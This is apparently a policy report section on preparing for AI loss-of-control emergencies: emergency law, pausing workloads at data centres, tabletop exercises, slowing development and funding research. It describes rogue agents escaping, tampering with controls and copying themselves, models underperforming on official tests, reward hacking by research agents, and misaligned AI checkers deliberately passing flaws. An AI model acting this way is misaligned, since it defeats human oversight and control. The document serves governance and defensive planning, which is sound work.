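Officials also need to be able to apply the test quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes eight criteria to work through in sequence and tests them on real incidents. But a long checklist leaves more room for error. If an incident had to meet all eight criteria, and officials judged each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, they would recognise only about two-thirds of real emergencies (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, if the errors are independent).

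### Declaring an emergency and stopping the work

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages are everywhere. Most governments would currently have to rely on general emergency laws. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting energy supplies or communications. Ministers could use it once rogue agents were attacking the power grid, but it would be much harder to use against an alarming speed-up in AI development inside a company's data centre, because the damage would still be hypothetical.

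American law has a different gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and block transactions, but only if the threat comes in whole or substantial part from outside the United States. An AI system that escaped from a data centre in California might not qualify. A law written for such emergencies could avoid weeks of argument by specifying which official may act, on what evidence and for how long. It should also name a deputy in case that official can't be reached when a threshold is crossed.

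Company staff will usually see trouble first, so they need the power to stop work without waiting for a government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that, in a single national or international project to build human-level AI, both leaders and technical staff be able to call an emergency pause. Ordinary companies could do the same. An engineer who has to persuade three managers before stopping a training run may not try, particularly if the run costs millions of dollars a day.

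The next order should go to the data centre's operator, which is often a different company from the AI developer. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data-centre operators agree in advance on how to pause specific AI research workloads. An operator can cut a machine's power or network connection from outside, even if AI agents have tampered with the AI company's own controls. Staff should disconnect and preserve the systems, not delete them, because investigators will need the model and its records to find out what it did and whether it left copies elsewhere.

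Much depends on decisions made long before the emergency. Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying an AI system examine its deployment context, its affordances (what it has the means to do) and its permissions (what it is allowed to do). They suggest treating AI research as a high-stakes context, like power grids and the military. An agent that analyses test results, for example, needs to read files but not to launch training runs or contact outside servers. If engineers never give it those abilities, they have less to take away in a crisis. They can do this without knowing whether the agent is misaligned. But companies will probably be tempted to loosen these limits, because they can work faster when agents have more freedom.

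Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. To prepare for the impossible cases, he wants governments to invest immediately in resilience that limits what a rogue system could attack.

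A government also can't count on a drastic last resort. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered extreme technical measures that a state might use quickly and alone against a rogue system that had already spread around the world, and found that every option had significant limits and risks. This is a strong argument for funding the early stages of a plan, when a pause affects one company rather than a whole country.

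### Alerting other countries

A government that loses control of an AI system has an urgent reason to tell its rivals, who may otherwise think the government is attacking them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of RAND exercises in which players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. If China had launched it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They could not do that and also cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks, which is what they wanted to do if a rogue AI agent had launched the attack.

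An early message could prevent the wrong response, but a rival might not believe it, because an attacker would also say that its AI had escaped and that the attacks weren't its own. Governments need to agree in advance on what evidence should accompany such a message. It could include records of the agents' activity and details that help other countries find them, but not the model weights or instructions for repeating the attack. Diplomats could use the existing channels between Washington and Beijing if someone has tested them before the crisis.

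Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements and protocols for international bodies to use when a crisis begins. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that could cover a shock caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write protocols for other cross-border incidents. Such bodies can act within their existing mandates without waiting for a new treaty, but they cannot make a country switch off a data centre, so their main use would be to spread information fast.

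### Keeping services running and ending the emergency

Switching off a widely used AI system could cause harm if hospitals, banks or water companies depend on it. The RAND players realized they didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, which systems they could disconnect, or how disconnecting them would affect the economy. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. Smith and colleagues report that some players wanted physical off-switches in robots and other machines, since a software switch might not work on a compromised system. But somebody could misuse physical switches, which also raise questions about civil rights and security.

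The players identified several measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible for the attack, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Governments can already start listing which essential services use which AI models, requiring manual backups where a failure would kill people, and setting up communications that don't depend on the affected networks. A hospital that rehearses a day without its AI system will also be better prepared for a power cut.

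People will want to know what to do. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that officials preferred giving specific, practical information to those most exposed over issuing broad warnings or staying silent. Players in RAND's exercises worried that people would panic or act on their own. A water company needs to know which controllers to disconnect, while most households need to know only whether the tap water is safe.

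Ending the emergency is hard because nobody can easily prove that a rogue system is gone, and officials who keep their powers until they are certain may keep them forever. Suppose an AI agent has made 100 copies of itself, and a search has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Ideally, emergency powers would lapse on a fixed date unless a legislature renewed them, and the search for copies would then continue under ordinary law. The company could restart paused work in steps, first with fewer permissions and closer monitoring. People who did not order the shutdown should check that the fault has been found, and the government should publish their findings. Stix and colleagues add that the risk returns whenever a system or its use changes, so finding one model safe would not show that its successor is safe.

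### Ways to slow development

An emergency plan deals with a danger that has already appeared. Governments could also slow AI research beforehand, to give people time to check each new system before it builds the next. Chan and colleagues list several ways to do this without choosing between them.

A government could let a company continue only while it meets safety conditions, such as reliable monitoring of its automated research. A careful company would lose little time under this rule. But nobody yet knows how to show that the monitoring of a very capable system is good enough, so regulators might approve too much or block everything.

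Another plan is to limit the pace of capability growth by law. In the fast case above, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. If the law allowed no more than one doubling every 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, the nine would take 40.5 months, nearly two years longer. The limit would have little effect at first, since the first three doublings would take 13.5 months instead of 10.5. It would matter most at the end, when a doubling would otherwise take about two weeks. In the slow case, where a shortage of compute slows progress, no doubling takes less than 4.5 months, so the limit would never apply. People who disagree about whether an explosion will happen could therefore accept a limit at today's pace. The limit would be hard to enforce, because software quality is hard to measure and a company could make its models do worse on the official tests.

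Pausing a particular workload is narrower still. Officials could stop AI agents from designing new models while customers keep using existing ones. They would need to tell the two kinds of work apart inside a data centre, but companies could label one as the other. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some automated research only on networks with no outside connection, which would slow the work slightly and make it harder for an AI to escape.

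The most ambitious option is an international agreement that each country can verify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition and apply these rules:

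| Computation used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading NVIDIA chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialised ones for uses such as self-driving cars.

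Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They propose this because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in about two years and fall below the limit. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly, as the transformer did by a factor of about seven. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The halt could last decades, until scientists had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

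AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, shares the aim but takes the opposite approach to research. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would have become fully automated. They delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public so that each country can see what the others are doing. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Openness would make secret projects easier to notice and would stop a few people from gaining too much power. It would also give anyone outside the deal every new training method, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent. So openness is safe only if inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

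The *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Amodei's September essay ask for much less:

| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | Develop tools that could slow AI if necessary |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | AI companies | Pace their progress; Anthropic also promises auditors permanent access |
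| AI 2040 | The United States and China | Delay superintelligence until 2040 and publish all AI research |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | Forbid large training runs and some research, perhaps for decades |

The letter asks for the means to slow AI development but doesn't say when to use them, which probably helped it attract so many signatures from people who build AI. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. His point also applies to the more ambitious plans, because verification takes years to build. Scher and colleagues recognise that there is no political will for their agreement and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures that would look a lot like what the letter requests.

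### Objections to slowing down

Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to stop AI research could use it to favour one company. The European exercises showed how officials could do this without being corrupt. The dangerous model came from a company that the state had publicly backed and funded, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The law can reduce such favouritism by setting the same published thresholds for every developer and letting a court review each order within days.

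The broader plans require more intrusive powers, including surveillance of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, citizens would bear the surveillance for decades before anyone could build one.

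Slowing down also delays cures and other benefits, and people will die who might have lived. A three-day pause in one company's research would do far less of this harm than a halt of several decades, because many people waiting for treatment could die before the longer halt ended. Continued use of existing AI systems would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Rivals may not comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The United States could therefore pause for a few weeks without losing its lead, but not for several years. Even a verified agreement could fail if a government built a secret data centre or left the agreement openly, and enforcing it might start a conflict. Given this uncertainty, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and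 Promoting Stability* that the United States restrict nothing and instead become resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops. That protects against rivals who ignore a treaty, but competition would still set the pace of research.

Experts have not been optimistic about legislation either. In early 2025, 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical with each round. The break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own calls for restraint came later, and may have changed their view of what is feasible.

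These objections are weakest against short, narrow pauses that officials can easily reverse, and strongest against a long global halt. A government that is unsure about the danger can reasonably prepare for short, narrow pauses now. It can also fund research on verification, which a longer halt would require if one ever became necessary.

### Written scenarios

The easiest way to test a plan is to write down, step by step, how it would succeed. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and applied it to its own proposal in *Plan A*. Its researchers think most AI policies fail the test, because trying to describe a plausible success reveals gaps or unpleasant side effects. For example, if a rule lets officials pause any dangerous training run, the writer has to answer questions that a policy paper can skip, such as who notices the run, how that person reaches the official, what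 the company's lawyers do in the meantime and whether a foreign rival carries on.

People seldom test a policy by writing a scenario. AI 2040 suggests they avoid it because it might expose flaws in a policy they favour, and doing it for a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain. But a writer can also make a weak plan appear to work by inventing convenient events, such as a Chinese leader agreeing at the right moment. Opponents of a plan should therefore write their own scenario, starting from the same date and showing how the plan fails.

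Groups can also develop scenarios together. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office spent a full day working through possible futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

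In a tabletop exercise, other people make the decisions that a writer would otherwise invent. RAND has published several reports on its "Infinite Potential" series, and according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of such simulations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen players typically act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. It proceeds as follows:

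1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they ask questions.
2. They discuss what it means and recommend a response to the president, while a notetaker records the discussion.
3. The expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
4. They look back at their first decisions, and sometimes discuss what the country could have done beforehand.
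5. Analysts compare the notes from several groups to find the judgments on which the decisions depended and the plans or abilities that players lacked.

The Robot Insurgency scenario is the closest to a runaway. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, have spread around the world and are taking over factories for unknown reasons. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan to find compromised systems and shut them down, and recognised that the United States didn't have one. They also wanted a way to work out what the agents were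 trying to do and how to communicate with them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game about a race to AGI. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Over six runs, players who believed that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Since the players had the same briefing, the difference came from beliefs they already held, which research could test.

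Shamir and colleagues ran the European exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in each. In the scenario, criminals first exploit a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safety constraints, and ministers lose the influence they had over the first developer. The officials wanted independent experts who could judge a model's dangers, because they had been relying on the developer's account. They found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

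Another RAND scenario, about a virus designed with AI, involved 119 players in ten exercises. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that better biological surveillance and early warning were the top needs. In all four scenarios, the players lacked information more than courage or authority. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND helped design every exercise and used the same two-turn method, in which players start with an incomplete briefing.

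Chan and colleagues also point to two exercises from outside RAND, Intelligence Rising and one that the AI Futures Project runs alongside *AI 2027*. Players in these exercises represent companies as well as governments and make choices as AI advances, so they can cause a crisis or avoid one. RAND's players must respond to a crisis the designers have already written. The open-ended design suits questions about racing and cooperation, while RAND's is better for finding gaps in an emergency plan.

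### What exercises cannot establish

No exercise can show how likely a runaway is, because the designers decide that it happens. They also decide how bad it is. The Robot Insurgency players found the second stage almost hopeless partly because, in the script, the agents had already spread everywhere. If the agents had been confined to one data centre, the same players might have concluded that a quick shutdown would work.

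Some of the assumptions are less visible. RAND tells players to assume that technology and world politics are much the same as today. This keeps a two-hour session manageable, but it leaves out the rapid improvement that defines an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would be considerably more capable by the second meeting than at the first. The AI agents in the story also follow a script, whereas a real system might read the government's emergency plan and work around it.

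There were too few runs to measure how well a plan works. A plan that fails in 30 per cent of crises would still succeed in four exercises out of four about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the groups were very different. In one, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND's researchers plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

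Designers can learn more by changing one assumption at a time. They could tell a random half of the groups that the agents have spread worldwide and tell the rest that they have not, or let some groups use a written emergency plan while others improvise. Someone who doubts the whole scenario should help write the script. An AI security expert could play the rogue system and choose its moves freely, which would show whether the plan works against an opponent that adapts.

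Drills can test practical details that discussion cannot. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers regularly practise their procedures for escalating a warning. A company could call its emergency contacts without notice one night and record how many answer. It could order a data centre to pause a harmless research job and time how long that takes. A hospital could switch to its manual backup for an hour. If the plan allows one hour for a pause and the drill takes nine, the plan is wrong.

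British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016 but did not act on all of the lessons. After each exercise or drill, the government should therefore assign each fault to a named official, with a deadline for fixing it, and repeat the test once the official reports that the fault is fixed.

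## Which research should come first, and how much is it worth?

An emergency plan depends on answers that nobody yet has. An official who can pause a company's automated research still doesn't know whether AI progress would accelerate rapidly without new chips, or whether the AI systems involved are hiding anything. Research could answer some of these questions, but few people are qualified to do it and time may be short, so funders need a way to decide which research to support first.

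### Four tests for a research project

A funder can ask four questions about any proposal:

- Would the answer change somebody's decision?
- Could it arrive in time?
- Would somebody else do the work anyway?
- Would it help if no runaway ever happened?

The first two criteria come from the value of information. A poor score on any of the first three leaves a project with little value against a runaway, so it makes sense to multiply them. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of changing a decision, an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time and a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would do it. If these are independent, the project keeps 36 per cent of its full value (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). A more exciting project with chances of 90, 30 and 30 per cent keeps only 8 per cent. The project's benefit if there is no runaway is then added, and may justify the project by itself.

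### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu measure this with σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, and a software explosion requires only that r, the returns to research effort, be above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress, and an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion.

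Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

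The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result is also uncertain, because calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

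This is why Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, want researchers to give teams random amounts of compute and see how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour too. That is expensive with human staff, so they suggest using AI agents instead. Such an experiment might work as follows:

1. Choose a task with a clear score, such as reducing the computation needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard.
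2. Randomly give some groups one AI agent and others 100. Vary the compute for experiments separately.
3. After a fixed time, compare how much each group has improved the training method.
4. Retrain models at several larger sizes with the best methods, to see whether the gains survive.

Software for part of this already exists. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops the agent when its money runs out. An experimenter can change the budget without changing the rest of the task.

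The formula that Whitfill and Wu use predicts what such an experiment would find. If compute makes up two-thirds of research costs and progress rises in proportion to research effort, adding labour without compute multiplies the speed of progress by these amounts:

| How well labour replaces compute | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 1.30 | 20 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 1.26 | 4.6 |
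| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 |

If a company doubled its human teams, the results would hardly distinguish between the first three rows. AI agents are cheaper subjects, and also better ones because an experimenter can multiply their number by 100. But many copies of one model may all try the same idea. To check for this, some groups should get 100 times as much of both labour and compute. If those groups still make little progress, the cause is probably duplication rather than a shortage of chips.

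A result near 20 would make a sudden software explosion much more plausible. Governments should then have monitoring in place before companies finish automating their research, and couldn't rely on a shortage of chips to slow the explosion. If the result were near 1, officials could worry less about a sudden runaway and watch chip production instead. Limiting compute for experiments would also be an effective way to slow AI progress.

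The fourth step matters because small experiments can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older kind of language model, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer without the changes made since 2017, each at several sizes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it estimates that training methods have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over three years, those rates give gains of about 3-fold and 16-fold. Ho and Whitfill concede that only a few organisations can afford a full-size test. They also propose measuring how much progress comes from better data, because an explosion would look less likely if data explained most of the progress.

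One reader of their essay doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. He would rather examine the tasks that AI systems must master and the obstacles to automating them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, came closer to this by running a version of the self-improvement loop. Over eight days, an AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code, and the system kept only the seven that did better on hidden tests with the same budget. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years.

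An intelligence explosion also requires improved agents to become better at making improvements. When the team had one of the new agents do the rewriting, the results were too noisy to show whether it rewrote agents better than the human-built one did, and more runs cost too much. The first two successes came within six attempts, while the other five took 79 more, which looks like diminishing returns. But this was one run, and the underlying AI models did not change. Paying for repeats would be a good use of public money, provided the researchers can report how fast the agents improved without publishing instructions for building them.

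Some of the most valuable research needs no experiments. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop is not yet self-sustaining partly because they assumed that software efficiency triples each year. They also list an estimate of tenfold growth. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the return to research roughly doubles, and the loop becomes self-sustaining when each point of AI capability raises research effort by about 7 per cent, rather than 15. The engineers' own estimates imply a gain of 9 per cent, which, taken at face value, would put the loop above the lower threshold. Companies could help settle the question by disclosing how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024.

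### Alignment, verification and defence

Research on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, known as alignment, could remove the cause of the danger. Companies already pay for some of it because customers want models that follow instructions. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model would misbehave once someone trusted it with something important. Public money should therefore favour detecting hidden misbehaviour, which would also help a regulator decide whether to let automated research continue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* recommends robust technical safeguards before companies automate AI research, so this work may be needed soon.

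Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with tax incentives, compute, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone makes it. Such commitments are well suited to detection, since a government could promise to buy any monitor that finds 95 per cent of the sabotage that testers have planted in a realistic copy of a company's systems. They are much less suited to alignment as a whole, because nobody knows how to write the test that an aligned superintelligence would have to pass.

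Verification research is about how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, from security features built into chips to protection for whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. A company gains little by proving to a foreign government that its data centre is idle, so most of this work will not happen unless governments pay for it.

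Research on society's defences should begin with the steps that AI can't speed up, such as vaccine production. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate both attack and defence in computer security, but might not accelerate both in biology. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Banks and software companies already have good reasons to pay for much of the work on digital defence.

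| Research | Decision it could change | Time needed | Done anyway? | Useful without a runaway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the feedback loop | How soon to prepare, and whether limits on compute would work | Months for a rough answer | Inside companies, but mostly unpublished | A little, for forecasting |
| Alignment and detection | Whether automated research may continue | Unknown for alignment; perhaps a year or two for useful monitors | Partly | Yes |
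| Verification | Whether rivals can agree to slow down | Years | Hardly at all | A little, for other agreements |
| Society's defences | Which weak points to protect first | Months for software, years for factories | Much of it | Yes |

Measuring the feedback loop should come first, because it is cheap and the result affects how urgent everything else is. Verification should start at the same time, because it takes a long time and few others fund it. Detection should get the largest share of the money. Health and security budgets can pay for most of the defensive work, which is worth doing anyway. Someone who expects full automation within a year should move the verification money to detection, because verification would come too late.

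The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the best-known attempt to agree on such a list. Researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions drew it up after a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. All three areas include work on alignment and detection, and the third also includes research on society's resilience. The feedback loop has no area of its own, which is understandable in a document about AI safety, because whether labour can replace compute is largely an economic question.

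The consensus also identifies research that competitors can safely share, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information. This adds a fifth question to the earlier four, which is whether a rival could use the result to develop AI faster. Detection and verification do well on this test, while experiments that improve AI agents do badly. But the consensus lists worthwhile topics more than it ranks them. That probably made it easier for people from rival countries and companies to sign, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose among the topics.

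### Can AI systems do the safety research?

If AI systems can automate AI research, they might also automate the research that makes AI safe. Early results are encouraging. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts did. In some situations they also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops accept papers more readily than the main conferences.

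The safety problem comes from an April 2026 project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on "weak-to-strong" supervision. In these experiments, a weak AI model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. Researchers then measure how much of its full ability the stronger model shows. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do, without correct answers to check against. The task suits automation because researchers in these experiments do have the correct answers, so an AI agent can try hundreds of methods and see at once which works best.

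An agent that works towards a score may learn to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on a kind of programming task that they had not used to develop their agents. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the improved one, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. The researchers had not tried to reduce it, but they had hidden the scores that decided which agents survived, so an agent gained little by gaming the scores it could see. Anyone who automates safety research should also hide the scores used to select agents. A rate of 32 per cent is still far too high for research that people's control of AI depends on.

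Hidden scores work only when somebody can calculate the true result. Researchers can quickly find out that a method for speeding up a program has failed by timing the program, but a faulty method for detecting deception may look perfect until it misses a model's deception. People would have to check research on detecting deception by reading the argument and repeating the experiments, which could take longer than the AI system took to produce the research.

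A second AI system could check the first, but the two may share blind spots. Suppose 10 of every 100 findings contain a serious flaw, and the checker catches 90 per cent of the flaws it can recognise. If it can recognise all 10, it misses one on average. If it can recognise only five, it misses 5.5. Two copies of the same model are particularly likely to share blind spots, and if they are misaligned, both might deliberately let a flaw through. Checkers should therefore come from different developers where possible, and people should regularly test them on findings that contain deliberately planted errors.

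Automated safety research also competes for chips with automated research on making AI more capable. If a company gives its safety agents 5 per cent of its research compute, both kinds of work may speed up tenfold while safety stays as far behind as before. A promise to automate safety research therefore means little unless the company says how much compute that research will get. People can usefully start building the tests by which they will later judge the AI systems' work, since it would be unwise to let the systems write those tests themselves.

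### How much Jones's model would spend

In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. He then asks how much of its income a society should spend each year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, using these inputs:

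| Input | Main case | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | 180 years of consumption, or $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

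People in the model care only about their own lives. By the time the danger arrives they will be ten years older, so with some discounting their remaining lives are worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1 per cent risk is removable, so removing it is worth 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 of a year's income to each person. For small amounts, the best share of income to spend each year is then roughly

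s ≈ 0.6 − 1/(ξT) = 0.6 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4.

The subtraction allows for how effective the spending is. A society that gave up 40 per cent of its income would feel the loss badly, so the approximation fails here. The full calculation takes this into account and gives 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
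|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the main case because less money is needed. The best budget is also smaller at 20 per cent, because each dollar achieves so little. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × 0.6 is greater than about 1, so the best budget is zero if a year's GDP would remove less than roughly 15 per cent of the removable risk.

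Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in 33 per cent. These results depend on the ranges, and nobody has measured ξ. The model therefore supports finding out what works much more strongly than it supports any particular budget.

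The model isn't specific to research on runaway AI either. It includes people using AI to make a deadly virus but leaves out a loss of control that everyone survives. Its budget covers every kind of protection, from research to vaccine factories. No research field could sensibly spend 15.8 per cent of American GDP, more than $4 trillion a year.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion without such a model in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think appeals to trillions of future lives would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people alive today that voters would not accept. They argue that governments can justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes with just the cost-benefit rules they already apply to road safety and pollution, which count the lives of present citizens.

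At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Reducing the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. A $1 billion research programme pays for itself if it lowers that chance by about one in 3.4 million.

Jones's answer depends on how well spending works across the whole economy, while this method only compares one project's benefits with its costs. It therefore works for a small programme even if a huge one would be wasteful. Its weakness is that a project needs to lower the risk by only one in 3.4 million to pass. Almost any enthusiast can claim that, and nobody could measure the effect. Cost-benefit analysis can show that the field deserves more money, but the four tests are still needed to choose between projects.

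### What governments and companies spend now

No published figure covers all spending on AI safety, and the partial figures cover different things. In 2023, Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, an initial £100 million for testing and research on many dangers, including misuse by criminals. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with partners from other governments, industry and philanthropy, began with £15 million for alignment research alone. Neither figure is an annual total.

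Company spending is even harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, or on how that compares with their other research costs. A total for safety would also depend on what counts as safety spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it.

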